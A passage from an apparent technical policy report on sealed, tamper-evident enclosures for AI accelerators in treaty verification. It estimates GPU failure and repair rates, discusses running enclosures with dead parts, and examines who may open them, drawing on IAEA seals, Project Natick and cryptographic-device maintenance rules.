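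Its competitor Thales made the opposite choice on at least one product. In Thales' *Power Supply and Fan Maintenance*, opening the fan bay counts as tampering, and the customer has to restart the device and log in again with a physical key and a secret before it goes back to work. Cleaning the dust filter in front of the bay has no such effect. That is tolerable for a box whose fan seldom fails. On thousands of AI servers, each fan repair would become a security procedure. (An accelerator also gives off far more heat than a key-storage module, so the vents would have to be larger and harder to protect.)

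Of the parts that could be moved outside the seal, network cards are the hardest to move. A network card can normally read and write a server's memory directly, which is a large part of why it is fast. If its slot were outside the seal, an operator could plug in a device that imitates a network card and try to read whatever memory the server lets it reach. In the flexHEG design, a card outside the seal would handle only traffic that the guarantee processor had already checked.

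The layout of existing servers is also an obstacle. Changing a network card in NVIDIA's DGX B200 involves removing the card above it and an internal cable, according to the *DGX B200 Service Manual*. Vera Rubin trays look more promising because the network cards are in a front bay and the GPU boards are in a separate rear bay. A seal could in principle surround only the rear bay. The connection between the bays would then cross the wall of the enclosure, and the guarantee processor would have to guard it.

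### The opening rate

Suppose an enclosure contains *N* accelerators, and each has on average *r* failures a year that need a repair. If failures are independent and technicians open the enclosure for every one, then

expected openings per year = *N* × *r*

chance of no opening in a year = exp(−*N* × *r*).

This is close to the earlier formula for the chance that an enclosure contains a dead accelerator, except that a replacement can also fail.

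No operator of a very large cluster has published *r* directly, so it has to come from interruption counts. In the 32,000-GPU job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, 214 of the 678 interruptions came from HBM or other parts of the GPU package. With 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and eight GPUs in each server,

*r* = (214 / 678) × (2.3 / 1,000) × 365 / 8 ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3% a year.

Meta's own account of the Llama 3 training run, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a higher figure. It attributes 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to HBM, over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, so

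*r* = (220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9% a year. Counting all six categories that Meta labels as GPU problems, including the GPU's control processor and silent data corruption, would raise it to 11%.

Meta's table gives the share of interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. The counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the mistake. If the percentage were right, there would have been about 126 such interruptions and *r* would be 8.2%, which makes little difference here.

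Rates of 3.3% and 9% give the following results:

| Enclosure | Accelerators | Expected openings a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 | 0.03–0.09 | 3–9% |
| GB200 compute tray | 4 | 0.13–0.36 | 12–30% |
| Eight-GPU server | 8 | 0.26–0.72 | 23–51% |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 2.4–6.5 | 91–99.8% |

A sealed server might well go a year without being opened, but a sealed rack almost certainly would not. Someone would have to open the rack every eight weeks at the higher rate and every 22 weeks at the lower one.

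An installation of 100,000 accelerators would have about 9 to 25 openings a day, whatever the size of the enclosures, as long as each failure leads to one opening. With rack-sized enclosures, the average accelerator would be exposed between 2.4 and 6.5 times a year, almost always because of a fault in another accelerator. If each server had its own enclosure, the average accelerator would be exposed less than once a year.

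### Why the true rate could be lower or higher

Many of the interruptions behind these figures probably ended with a reset or a reboot rather than a new part. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that significant manual intervention was necessary only three times in the 54 days. That count refers to keeping the training job going. There may have been more than three repairs, because automation could take a bad server out of the job and leave it for someone to fix later.

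Delta's rates of 0.4% a year for A100s and 0.8% for H100s are still the best evidence on actual replacements. At those rates, an eight-GPU server would have a 3–6% chance of needing to be opened within a year, a rack would need to be opened roughly once every two to three and a half years, and 100,000 accelerators would require one or two openings a day. These rates come from only six replacements, on GPUs that were often idle, so they are better treated as a lower bound than as a forecast for a busy training cluster.

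Planned work should add few openings. Meta interrupted the Llama 3 run another 47 times on purpose, for jobs such as firmware upgrades and changes to the configuration or dataset. Operators can normally do these over the network without opening the enclosure.

Other components raise the rate by an amount that depends on which of them are inside the enclosure. In the Llama 3 run, network cards, drives, power supplies, CPUs, system memory and other server parts caused 21 interruptions, which would add about 0.9 percentage points to *r*. In Meta's newer job, PCIe devices, drives, system memory and cooling caused 156 interruptions. Counting all 156 would raise *r* from 3.3% to 5.7%, and the chance that a sealed server needs opening within a year from 23% to 37%.

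The benefit of moving parts outside the seal is therefore hard to predict. It would have avoided at most about 9% of the openings in the Llama 3 run and about 42% in the newer job, assuming that all of these parts can move. In the newer job, some of the PCIe errors came from the GPUs, and the firmware bug behind many of the drive failures may not have required new drives. However, interruption counts exclude most failures of power supplies and fans, so leaving those parts outside could avoid more openings than these figures show.

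A sealed rack would also enclose parts that these counts hardly cover. A Vera Rubin rack has nine switch trays and a spine at the back that, according to Tom's Hardware, contains 5,000 copper cables. Neither Meta job provides a failure rate for such hardware, so the figure of 2.4 to 6.5 openings per rack covers only accelerators.

Failures also cluster, as Meta's silent data corruption did, so the formula overstates how many enclosures need opening. If the average faulty GPU caused three interruptions before the operator replaced it, there would be a third as many openings. At the 9% rate, a sealed server's chance of being opened within a year would then drop from 51% to 21%.

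Failures also cluster in time, so inspectors would have to cope with days when openings are well above average. Even if failures were perfectly random, an installation averaging nine openings a day would have 15 or more about one day a month. Real computing clusters are more erratic than that, as the sevenfold swings on Meta's RSC-1 showed.

### Saving up repairs

With spare servers in reserve, an operator can resume training before anyone touches a broken machine, and can wait to open the enclosure for repairs until the spares run low. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training the K2 language model on 60 servers with 480 GPUs, with four more servers in reserve. Whenever a server failed, the team moved its work to a spare and restarted from the last checkpoint. Hardware problems came up almost every week, a rate of roughly 11% per GPU per year for all kinds of hardware.

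One way to batch repairs is to visit on a schedule and open only the enclosures that contain a failure. If visits are *T* years apart, the expected number of openings per enclosure per year is

(1 − exp(−*N* × *r* × *T*)) / *T*.

The price is that dead accelerators sit idle until the next visit. The ranges below again use *r* = 3.3% and *r* = 9%.

| Repair schedule | Openings a year, eight-GPU server | Openings a year, 72-GPU rack | Accelerators dead on average |
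|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.26–0.72 | 2.4–6.5 | about 0% |
| Monthly | 0.26–0.70 | 2.2–5.0 | 0.1–0.4% |
| Quarterly | 0.26–0.66 | 1.8–3.2 | 0.4–1.1% |
| Yearly | 0.23–0.51 | 0.9–1.0 | 1.6–4.4% |

Batching repairs does very little for servers, because a single server rarely has two failures to combine, but it helps a lot for racks. At the higher failure rate, quarterly visits would halve the number of openings, and the cost of idle accelerators would stay within the extra 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept in typical circumstances. Yearly visits would cut openings by more than 80%, but at that failure rate the cost of idle accelerators would come close to the 5% that Petrie and Aarne associate with regulation.

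These figures assume that when one accelerator fails, the others around it keep working. If one failure takes a whole four-GPU tray out of use, 1.6–4.4% of the hardware would be idle under quarterly visits. If it takes out an eight-GPU server, 3.2–8.5% would be idle.

The operator could instead wait until a set number of accelerators in a rack have failed. Opening each rack at the third failure would mean 0.8 to 2.2 openings per rack a year, with an average of one accelerator in 72 (1.4%) dead at any time. Across 100,000 accelerators, this would cut the 9 to 25 openings a day to between three and eight. This works better than a fixed schedule because nobody opens a rack for a single failure, but the timing is less predictable for whoever has to be there. Neither policy helps with urgent faults, such as a coolant leak or a failure that takes down the whole rack.

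Batching repairs would mean far fewer openings, but it would not reduce the number of parts going in and out. Technicians would still install 9 to 25 new accelerators a day in an installation of this size. If the replaceable unit were a board of eight, as it was for Dell's A100s, they would install between 72 and about 200 a day.

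## Can an enclosure stay shut and work around its failures?

An enclosure repaired only once a year already runs with failed accelerators for months. An operator could instead schedule no visits, switch off each accelerator as it fails, and retire the whole enclosure once those left are too few or too old to be worth running. The seal would then stay intact from installation to retirement, and nobody would have to supervise a repair. Whether this is affordable depends mostly on how many accelerators fail and whether the rest can keep working without them.

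### A rack sealed for four years

Petrie and Aarne suggest over-provisioning the enclosure by installing more accelerators than the work requires, so that the system still functions after a few failures. They compare this to a solid-state drive, which contains more memory than its stated capacity. When one region wears out, the controller replaces it with a spare, and the owner notices nothing until the spares run out. HBM does the same on a smaller scale when it remaps a faulty row. But a spare region of flash memory costs very little, whereas a spare accelerator costs as much as a working one, so it matters how many a rack would need.

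If *N* accelerators each fail at a rate of *r* a year and nobody replaces them, the expected number of dead ones after *T* years is

*N* × (1 − exp(−*r* × *T*)).

The table below applies this to a 72-GPU rack, using the range of 3.3–9% a year from Meta's training jobs. It assumes that every failure is permanent and disables only one GPU.

| Time sealed | Dead GPUs at the end | Capacity lost at the end | Average capacity lost over the period |
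|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5–12 | 6–16% | 3–8% |
| 4 years | 9–22 | 12–30% | 6–16% |
| 6 years | 13–30 | 18–42% | 9–23% |

At the much lower replacement rates on the Delta supercomputer, only one or two of the 72 GPUs would die in four years.

An operator would have to buy about 7–19% more racks to get the same total work out of them if they were sealed for four years. That is more than the 5% Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept under regulation, but just within the 20% they associate with high-level political backing. The true cost is probably somewhat lower, because most of the loss comes late, when newer chips have made the old ones less valuable. For example, if the value of a GPU's work halved every two years, dead GPUs would reduce the rack's lifetime value by about 5–13%.

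Four years is a plausible working life for a chip at the frontier of AI development. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator generation stays useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. A rack bought just as the successor appears could therefore be retired without anyone having opened it. A rack bought earlier would have to last longer, and an owner who moved it to less demanding work would want it to last longer still. *Hyrax*, a study of Microsoft's cloud by Lyu, You and colleagues (2023), reports that major cloud providers now keep ordinary servers for at least six years.

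The location of the spares also affects how many the operator needs. Suppose each rack has 72 GPUs and must always have 64 working, which leaves eight spares. On average, the ninth failure would come after about four years at the lower failure rate, but after only 18 months at the higher one. After four years, about one in 20 racks would have 14 or more dead GPUs at the lower rate, or 29 or more at the higher rate. Spares sealed inside one rack can't help another. If the operator can move work between racks, it is cheaper to buy extra racks for the whole cluster, because these only have to cover the average loss.

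### Losing one GPU without losing its neighbours

All these figures assume that when one GPU fails, the others keep working. If each failure disabled an entire four-GPU tray, a rack sealed for four years would lose about seven of its 18 trays at the lower rate and 14 at the higher rate, or 30 to 55 GPUs instead of 9 to 22. A rack meant to stay shut therefore needs a way to cut off one faulty GPU while the CPUs, power and cooling on its tray keep working for the other three.

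The network also affects how well over-provisioning works. Petrie and Aarne expect it to work better in a rack like the NVL72 than in Google's TPU clusters. In the NVL72, every GPU connects to central switches, so a dead GPU doesn't block the path between any two others. TPUs form a grid in which each chip links directly to a few neighbours and passes on traffic for chips further away, so traffic has to be rerouted around a dead chip. Petrie and Aarne say that a single failed device would cause non-trivial routing problems, but they don't estimate how much performance a grid would lose. In the switched layout, though, a failed switch can affect every GPU in the rack.

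Dead chips also create a problem for the verifier, because a failed chip and a disconnected one both stop responding. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any accelerator that misses one. Harack and colleagues describe a similar scheme in which the hardware answers cryptographic challenges every few seconds. But they warn that AI chips fail so often that a lost connection is not reliable evidence of tampering, and they recommend combining it with other information, such as data on electric power and network traffic. Investigators can't look inside a rack that never opens, so by the fourth year the verifier would need indirect evidence of this kind that 9 to 22 unresponsive GPUs were really dead.

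### Data centres in shipping containers

Harack and colleagues propose containerised data centres that would have to tolerate the same losses. Each container would hold one or more pods, which are groups of dozens to hundreds of AI chips designed to work together. Both parties would inspect the hardware before sealing it, and the container would then have to stay in digital contact with the verifier. As an alternative to spare capacity, the group suggests "graceful degradation", in which the container does less work as parts fail.

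They don't suggest what failure rate to plan for. If a container held four 72-GPU racks and failures followed Meta's figures, about 36 to 87 of its 288 GPUs would be dead after four years. With spare capacity, the prover would buy replacements for those GPUs on the first day. With graceful degradation, the prover would pay nothing extra at the start but would have 70–88% of the original computing power left after four years.

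A container may need spare communications equipment even more than spare GPUs. Harack and colleagues mention a possible rule that any container losing contact for more than a set number of seconds must come in for reinspection. A dead network card could then force a trip even if every GPU was working, whereas a dead GPU would not.

The group also considers an agreement under which containers would only run inference (using a finished model to answer requests) and training would take place at known sites. The group's aim is to let a state keep some inference capacity safe from attack while its training sites stay exposed. The restriction would also suit hardware that nobody can repair, because inference needs far fewer chips to work together than training does.

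### Two years on the sea floor

The best-known trial of sealed servers came from Microsoft's Project Natick, a research programme unrelated to AI governance. In June 2018, Microsoft lowered a steel vessel about the size of a 40-foot shipping container to the sea floor off Orkney, in Scotland. The vessel held 12 racks of standard data-centre servers in dry nitrogen, and Microsoft planned for up to five years without maintenance. Servers that failed early would go offline, and the company would eventually replace all the computers at once.

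Microsoft raised the vessel in July 2020. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of 855 servers had failed in 25 months and eight days. Microsoft ran another 135 servers in an ordinary data centre for comparison, and eight of those failed. The failure rates were 0.7% underwater and 5.9% on land, and Microsoft describes the underwater rate as one-eighth of the rate on land.

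The sources differ on some details. Microsoft itself counts 864 servers in the vessel, which hardly changes the result. TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* gives eight failures underwater instead of six. Eight failures would make the underwater rate about one-sixth of the land rate, so six is more consistent with Microsoft's claim.

The difference in failure rates is probably real, because a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials if both groups had the same underlying rate. But with so few failures, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The land rate could plausibly be anything from about two and a half to nearly 30 times the underwater rate.

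In Microsoft's account of the retrieval, its researchers offered two main explanations as hypotheses. Nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen, and no one was in the vessel to knock against components while replacing others. DCD adds the steady temperature of the sea. The researchers sent failed servers, cables and air samples for analysis. The explanation about the absence of people has some independent support, since Lyu and colleagues report that human repairs in Microsoft's cloud can interrupt nearby servers.

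The correct explanation matters for sealed AI hardware. If the main cause was the absence of people, any enclosure would get much of the benefit just by staying shut. If it was the nitrogen, the enclosure would have to be gas-tight. A stable temperature would be the hardest to reproduce, because AI chips heat up and cool down as their workload changes, wherever they are.

The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the two groups differed in all these respects at once. They may have differed in other ways too. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* asked whether the underwater servers had extra redundancy or a lighter workload. Microsoft says the servers were standard models, which partly answers the first question but not the second.

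A failure rate one-eighth as high would leave a 72-GPU rack with about one to three dead GPUs after four years instead of 9 to 22. That is much too optimistic as a forecast. Natick's servers drew about 280 watts each, while a single Nvidia B200 GPU can give off 1,200 watts, so the GPUs in three 72-GPU racks would use more power than the entire vessel. The servers on land failed at only about 2.8% a year, whereas 100 eight-GPU servers would have 26–72 GPU failures a year at the rates from Meta's jobs, many of them in HBM. Corrosion and knocks are more likely to damage connectors and boards than memory stacks inside a chip package, so sealing would probably prevent a smaller share of these failures.

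Natick is also much weaker evidence about shared equipment than about servers. It tested more than 850 servers but only one vessel, with one set of cooling, power and network connections. The vessel worked for two years, but a single vessel would usually do so even if one in four vessels of that design failed within that time.

DCD reported in 2024 that Project Natick was over. Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's cloud operations, said, "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world", but added that the project had worked and that Microsoft would apply the lessons elsewhere. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* points to the difficulty of sending workers underwater to fix servers, although Microsoft never planned to fix them. Others have continued with the idea. The Chinese company Highlander lowered a 1,433-ton commercial data centre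 into the sea off Hainan in 2023, according to DCD.

### Training through a failure

Spare GPUs are useful only if the software can keep running without the failed ones. In ordinary large-scale training, one failure stops every GPU in the job. Salpekar and colleagues limited the effect of a failure by dividing the job into replicas. Each replica is a group of thousands of GPUs with its own copy of the model and its own share of the training data. After each step, matching GPUs across the replicas add up their gradients (the corrections each has calculated for the model), and every copy applies the same total. If a GPU fails, only its replica stops, and the others leave that replica's gradients out of the total.

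Bringing the replica back is harder, because the other copies have been updated in the meantime. The restarted replica fetches the latest version of the model directly from healthy GPUs while they work on the next batch of data. It contributes zeros to the sum for that step, then applies the same total as the other replicas, which makes all the copies identical again.

On about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the time that the whole job stalls after a failure from 10 minutes to three and raised effective training time from 44% to 80%. Losing three minutes out of every 18 would leave 83%, so most of the remaining loss comes from those stalls. Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect on the model's accuracy with only 256 GPUs and found more variation during training but no significant difference in final quality.

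Meta's method makes failures less disruptive, but it doesn't make up for lost hardware. The broken replica needs a working GPU in place of the dead one before it can restart. Meta can keep a few GPUs on standby for this; without them, finding replacements can take up to five minutes. In a cluster of sealed racks, nobody would replenish the standbys, and 12–30% of the GPUs would be dead after four years. The operator could then break up one replica and use its GPUs as standbys for the others, so the job would shrink in steps without stopping for good.

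Losing a GPU within a replica is harder to work around. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's arithmetic between several GPUs, which have to exchange results many times in each step. Suppose a layer has 64 attention heads, which are parts that GPUs can calculate separately, and eight GPUs handle eight heads each. If one GPU fails, the other seven can't share 64 heads equally. With uneven tensor parallelism, six would take nine heads and one would take ten.

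The group has to wait for the GPU with ten heads, which takes 25% longer than before. The seven remaining GPUs would therefore work at 80% of the group's original speed, not the 87.5% expected from having seven of eight GPUs. This is a calculation for one layer, not a measurement. The remaining GPUs would also need enough free memory for the failed GPU's share of the model. In training, the slow group could delay every other group unless the operator gave it less data to process. It might be better to leave the whole group out of the training job and use it for something else.

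### Serving a model from a shrinking rack

Inference tolerates hardware failures better because an operator normally runs many separate copies of the model. If a GPU fails, the copy it belongs to stops, and the software sends new requests to the others. Users who were receiving an answer from that copy have to wait while another copy processes their conversation again, because the failed GPU held part of the model's working memory of the conversation.

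For example, a 72-GPU rack could run nine copies of a model that needs eight GPUs each. The first dead GPU would reduce this to eight copies and leave seven working GPUs spare. Those seven could replace the next seven GPUs to fail, so the rack wouldn't drop to seven copies until the ninth failure. With 22 dead GPUs, it would run six. This regrouping works only if any eight GPUs can communicate quickly with one another, which is another reason to prefer a switched rack to a grid.

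### Microsoft's experience with broken servers

Microsoft has tried fail-in-place in its Azure cloud, though on ordinary servers. Azure normally takes a server offline after a hardware fault until a technician has replaced every faulty part. The median repair takes three days, and one in a hundred takes 190 days or more. Hyrax, a system built by Lyu and colleagues, instead disables a faulty memory module, drive or fan, tests the server and returns it to service. It disables at most two parts of each type per server.

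Even a small loss of memory can slow a server down considerably, because processors normally spread data across all the memory modules and read from them in parallel. With two modules disabled, a simple approach reduced average memory bandwidth by up to 36%. Hyrax avoided almost all of this by placing each customer's program in parts of the memory that were still fast enough for it. This worked because many of Azure's customers rent only a small part of a server. A large training job uses every GPU at full speed, so it has no such spare capacity.

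In simulations of 66 clusters over six years, Hyrax reduced repairs by 50–60%. Microsoft had used the system for only a few months on some of its clusters, so the long-term figures come from replaying real failure records. The remaining repairs were necessary because a server can't work around a fault in a part it has only one of, such as the motherboard. Lyu and colleagues conclude that running for six to ten years without repairs would lose more capacity than most new data-centre designs could justify. They mention sealed containers on the ocean floor as a case where costs might rise even with Hyrax.

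Ben Cutler, the leader of Project Natick, reached a more favourable conclusion. He told Microsoft's news site that the vessel's failure rate was considerably lower than his economic model required to match the costs on land. The two views are compatible if sealing prevents most failures, because Hyrax's simulations used records from ordinary data centres. Nobody can yet assume that it does for AI hardware, so the Hyrax result is the safer guide.

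Hyrax shows that diagnosis is less of a problem when suspect parts are disabled rather than replaced. A technician who replaces a healthy part has wasted a visit, so diagnostic systems tend to wait until they are fairly sure of a fault. Disabling a healthy part by mistake does little harm by comparison. The operator of a sealed rack could therefore switch off a GPU on suspicion of silent data corruption, test it remotely for as long as necessary and switch it back on if it passes.

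Manufacturing defects are more worrying because they can make a whole batch of parts likely to fail early. Azure normally replaces the entire batch as a precaution, which happened about a dozen times in three years. Lyu and colleagues think Hyrax could have handled only one of those cases. The estimates for a sealed rack assume that GPUs fail independently, but the GPUs in one rack may well come from the same production batch. If that batch is bad, most of the rack could fail within a short time, however many spares it has. Mixing batches within each rack would reduce that risk.

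### Robots inside a closed room

If the enclosure is a whole room, a robot could replace parts without anyone going in. Spare parts and failed ones would both be stored inside the sealed room. Lyu and colleagues judged in 2023 that repair robots were not yet capable, versatile or economical enough to use at scale. Walsh told DCD, when asked about data centres run by robots without people, that Microsoft was more interested in using robots to move heavy servers and that it still needed people.

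Liquid-cooled AI racks are a difficult place to start with robotic repair. Lenovo's procedure for removing a tray involves a lifting machine, compressed air and nitrogen. NVIDIA's newer trays should be easier for a robot to handle because, according to NVIDIA, they have no internal cables or hoses.

Having a robot replace a whole tray whenever a GPU died would also be wasteful. A room with 100 racks contains 7,200 GPUs in 1,800 trays, and about 240 to 650 of the GPUs would fail each year. Replacing a tray each time would use up spares equal to 13–36% of the room's trays each year, and most of the GPUs removed would still work. Leaving the dead GPUs in place would reduce the room's computing power by only 3–9% over the same year. A robot would be more useful for replacing power supplies, switches and other parts that many GPUs depend on.

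The robot could break down too, and because it can reach every tray in the room, it could also tamper with them. The verifier would have to trust the robot's software as well as the hardware it repairs.

### Faults that spares can't fix

Spare GPUs don't help when the failed part serves the whole rack. Hyrax doesn't reduce work on power, network or cooling equipment, which would be the hardest equipment for a sealed rack to run without. A dead pump or a power fault can stop all 72 GPUs. A coolant leak may damage working trays if the operator doesn't shut the rack down, and nobody can mop it up or replace a hose without breaking the seal. A sealed rack also needs its tamper sensors and guarantee processor. Without them, the GPUs may still run, but the verifier can no longer rely on what the GPUs report.

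Even if only 1% of sealed racks a year had a fault of this kind, about 4% would be dead after four years, along with all their working GPUs. At 5% a year, it would be 18%. There is very little published data on actual rates. In the Meta job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, system cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions. Scaled to a 72-GPU rack, that is still an almost 9% chance of such an interruption over four years. But this estimate is based on just two events, in servers whose cooling may have little in common with that of a liquid-cooled rack.

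The same job had 36 interruptions from network switches and cables, compared with 2 from cooling. Most of that equipment probably connected servers to one another and would be outside a sealed rack. Some of the faults may have needed only a reset. NVIDIA's latest racks can route traffic around a failed switch, so losing one switch tray would slow the GPUs down but not disconnect them.

Builders can duplicate many of the other shared parts, as they already do with power supplies. It would be cheaper to leave pumps, power supplies and main coolant pipes outside the seal, where technicians can maintain and repair them as usual. The accelerators could then stay sealed for years, and only a fault in a shared part left inside would force the operator to either open the enclosure or write it off.

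## Who may open an enclosure, and under what procedure?

Even an enclosure designed to run with dead parts inside will sometimes need an urgent repair, such as replacing a failed switch tray that has cut off a whole rack. Somebody must have the authority to open it for such repairs. Whoever works inside can do harm that the other side may never discover. The operator's technician could attach a probe to a chip, and a foreign inspector could plant a bug or damage the machine.

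### Five candidates

| Who opens the enclosure | What the prover fears | What the verifier fears |
|---|---|---|
| The operator alone, keeping a log | False accusations when the log has a gap | Tampering that the log leaves out |
| The chip maker's technicians | Spying or sabotage for the maker's government | Collusion between the maker and its customer |
| The verifier's inspectors | Spying or sabotage by people with tools in their hands | Bribery of its own inspectors |
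| The operator's technicians, with the verifier's inspectors watching | Spying by eye or with a hidden device, and delays | Sleight of hand, and inattentive or bribed inspectors |
| A neutral body | Infiltration by the verifier | Infiltration by the prover |

The operator's own technicians are the cheapest choice, but a verifier who suspects the operator has little reason to trust a log the operator writes. Chip makers have the best-trained people, and NVIDIA already leaves GPUs off its lists of parts that customers may replace. But in an agreement between the United States and China, at least one side would have to admit technicians from a company under the other's jurisdiction. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial vendors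 to resist foreign governments, or even their own.

Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector who walks into a data centre is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive with human senses alone. The inspector would see the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, which are what the inspection is meant to check. They add that inspectors worked successfully at much more sensitive sites under the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles.

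That argument applies much less to inspectors who handle the hardware than to those who only look at it, so the prover is safer if its own technician does all the work while the inspectors watch. As a further protection, the MIRI working paper suggests that the prover could insist on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

A neutral body could open enclosures, but both sides would have to trust it. Harack and colleagues propose a workshop that the two sides verify and secure together, where their engineers can examine hardware at the same time. If each side instead tested a tray in private, whichever side had it last could alter it, and reversing the order would only give the other side that chance. The two sides could draw the order of testing at random and leave the end date open, so that neither knows when it has the last turn. Harack and colleagues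 think this could work if the tests are quick and cheap and reveal any alteration. For a routine GPU replacement, it is simpler to have both sides present at the rack.

### Repair rules in existing proposals

Harack and colleagues propose bringing inspectors back for repairs. They consider it infeasible to inspect every AI chip in detail at short intervals, but feasible to reinspect the small portion that operators have worked on. The cost of having an inspector at every repair remains unstudied.

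The MIRI working paper relies more on constant surveillance. The parties would monitor who enters and leaves the data centre and which devices each person touches, including during maintenance. Sensors would also check the servers for suspicious radio signals or sound, and would send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would check any tamper-evident seals only occasionally, in random samples.

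The working paper also warns that a cheating prover could dismiss a suspicious result as a malfunction. It recommends testing the system in advance to learn which false alarms are typical. The two sides would then agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of technical error or malice. Repair requests raise the same problem, because a prover who wants an enclosure opened could invent or cause a fault.

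Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty, also at MIRI. It would ban large AI training runs and require states to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Its articles on the location, production and use of chips contain no explicit rule about opening hardware for repair, but several provisions would affect it:

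- States would have to give at least 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips, even domestically, and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the transfer.
- In an emergency, a state could move chips first and report it as soon as practicable.
- A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.
- Facilities would have to be accessible to inspectors, for example within 12 hours of an international airport.
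- Sensitive sites might admit fewer foreign inspectors and rely more on automated checks.

If delivering a spare GPU counts as a transfer, the 14-day rule would force operators to order well ahead. At the 9 to 25 replacements a day estimated earlier for 100,000 accelerators, 126 to 350 spares would be awaiting approval at any time. This is a minor nuisance, because operators can keep a stock on site. The provision for sensitive sites is a bigger problem. Automated checks can replace much of an inspector's routine work, but somebody still has to open the enclosure when a part fails, and at a military site that person would probably work for the prover.

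### Seals that nuclear operators may handle

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long sealed equipment that other people need to use. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application, verification and removal by State operators*, a 2017 study from Sandia National Laboratories, explains that under IAEA practice a facility's operator may apply seals or remove them, but not both. An operator that did both could open a container, change its contents and seal it again without an inspector ever seeing the container.

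The Sandia study is about a Swedish repository for spent nuclear fuel, where someone would have to seal and unseal transport casks about once a day for decades. Even under the IAEA's rule, inspectors would have to be permanently present at one end of the route or the other. The study calls having inspectors attend every step an "onerous burden" and proposes developing seals that operators could apply, verify and remove themselves.

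The IAEA already uses electronic seals that operators and national authorities may attach or detach. Each seal sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre at short intervals. When someone opens the loop, the seal records the date, time and duration of the opening in encrypted memory. An earlier Sandia paper, *Application or removal of safeguards seals by facility operators*, considered using such a seal on shipments so that an inspector might not have to be present when they arrived.

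A seal that records when it is opened and closed would give a verifier a record independent of the operator's log. If the log listed a 40-minute GPU replacement but the seal had been open for three hours, the operator would have to explain the difference. But the seal can't record what the technician did while the enclosure was open.

The nuclear analogy is weakest here. Operators unseal a cask to take out fuel, which inspectors can count and measure, whereas technicians would unseal a server to change the hardware inside. Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that an advanced chip is free of hidden modifications without destroying the chip. A repair also involves removing and applying a seal in the same place within an hour or two. The IAEA's rule would require an inspector to attend at least one of those steps, but if the inspector attended only the second, the technician would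 be alone with the open machine before then.

### Standby inspectors and blocked cameras

The IAEA has also had to deal with equipment failures. Its 2014 guidance for states describes inspectors who had to be continuously present while operators moved spent fuel from reactors into dry storage. When the transfer equipment broke down, nobody knew how long the repair would take, so the inspectors either went back to the office or stayed on standby, sometimes for weeks.

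The IAEA eventually replaced the continuous presence of inspectors with surveillance, remote monitoring and unannounced inspections. Operators reported planned transfers, last-minute changes and equipment maintenance through an electronic mailbox, and no longer had to wait for an inspector before routine transfers. According to the agency, this saved both sides considerable resources without making the safeguards less effective.

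Some states required one of their own officials to attend every inspection, which made it hard to admit unannounced inspectors, and several of them changed their laws in preparation. Facilities also ran field trials to check that they could let inspectors in on time. AI data centres would probably need similar trials, particularly if the only people cleared to escort a foreign inspector work office hours.

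Maintenance can also interfere with surveillance. During an expansion of a spent-fuel store, workers installing new ventilation parked a crane in front of a camera. Inspectors had to visually check the building against its design information to confirm that nobody had changed the routes by which nuclear material could leave. A technician replacing a tray in a liquid-cooled rack might need a lifting machine, which could also block a camera's view of the technician's hands.

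### Erasing the keys before a repair

Makers of cryptographic devices use a simpler way to protect secrets from repair workers, which is to remove the secrets first. FIPS 140-2, a version of the American security standard for such devices, allows a device to have a "maintenance role" for people doing physical repairs or diagnostics. All unprotected secret keys must be erased whenever someone enters or leaves this role. The erasure on entry keeps the owner's keys from the technician, and the one on exit clears anything the technician loaded for testing.

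Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a similar procedure for the nShield Connect, one of its key-storage modules. If someone opens the lid, the device stops all cryptographic work and raises an alarm. The customer has to look for physical signs of tampering and, if there are none, reset the device to its factory state. Restoring the keys from a backup then requires a minimum number of administrators' smart cards, called a quorum.

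There is also a menu option to switch off the tamper detection, but using it resets the device too, so anyone who used it without permission would get a device with no keys in it. After such a reset, the device displays a warning that the protection is off before it asks for the administrators' cards, so they know this before they restore anything.

The analogy with AI hardware fails because the customer owns both the device and its keys, and so has no reason to hide a probe in the device before reloading them. The operator of a sealed AI server might do so. Erasing the keys would stop a technician from copying them during the repair, but it wouldn't stop a hidden probe from reading the new ones afterwards. Restoring the keys would also need a different quorum, with the verifier holding some of the cards.

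Payment terminals resemble sealed AI chips more closely, because the person holding the device may be the one who tampers with it. A shop keeps the terminal on its counter, but the keys inside protect banks and cardholders. Under the card industry's PCI standards, a terminal that accepts PINs must erase its keys when it detects an intrusion. Anyone who sends a terminal away for repair must make sure no keys remain in it. Loading a new key by hand takes at least two people, none of whom knows the whole key. Shops must also keep a list of their terminals, inspect them regularly and train staff to check the identity of anyone who claims to be there to repair one.

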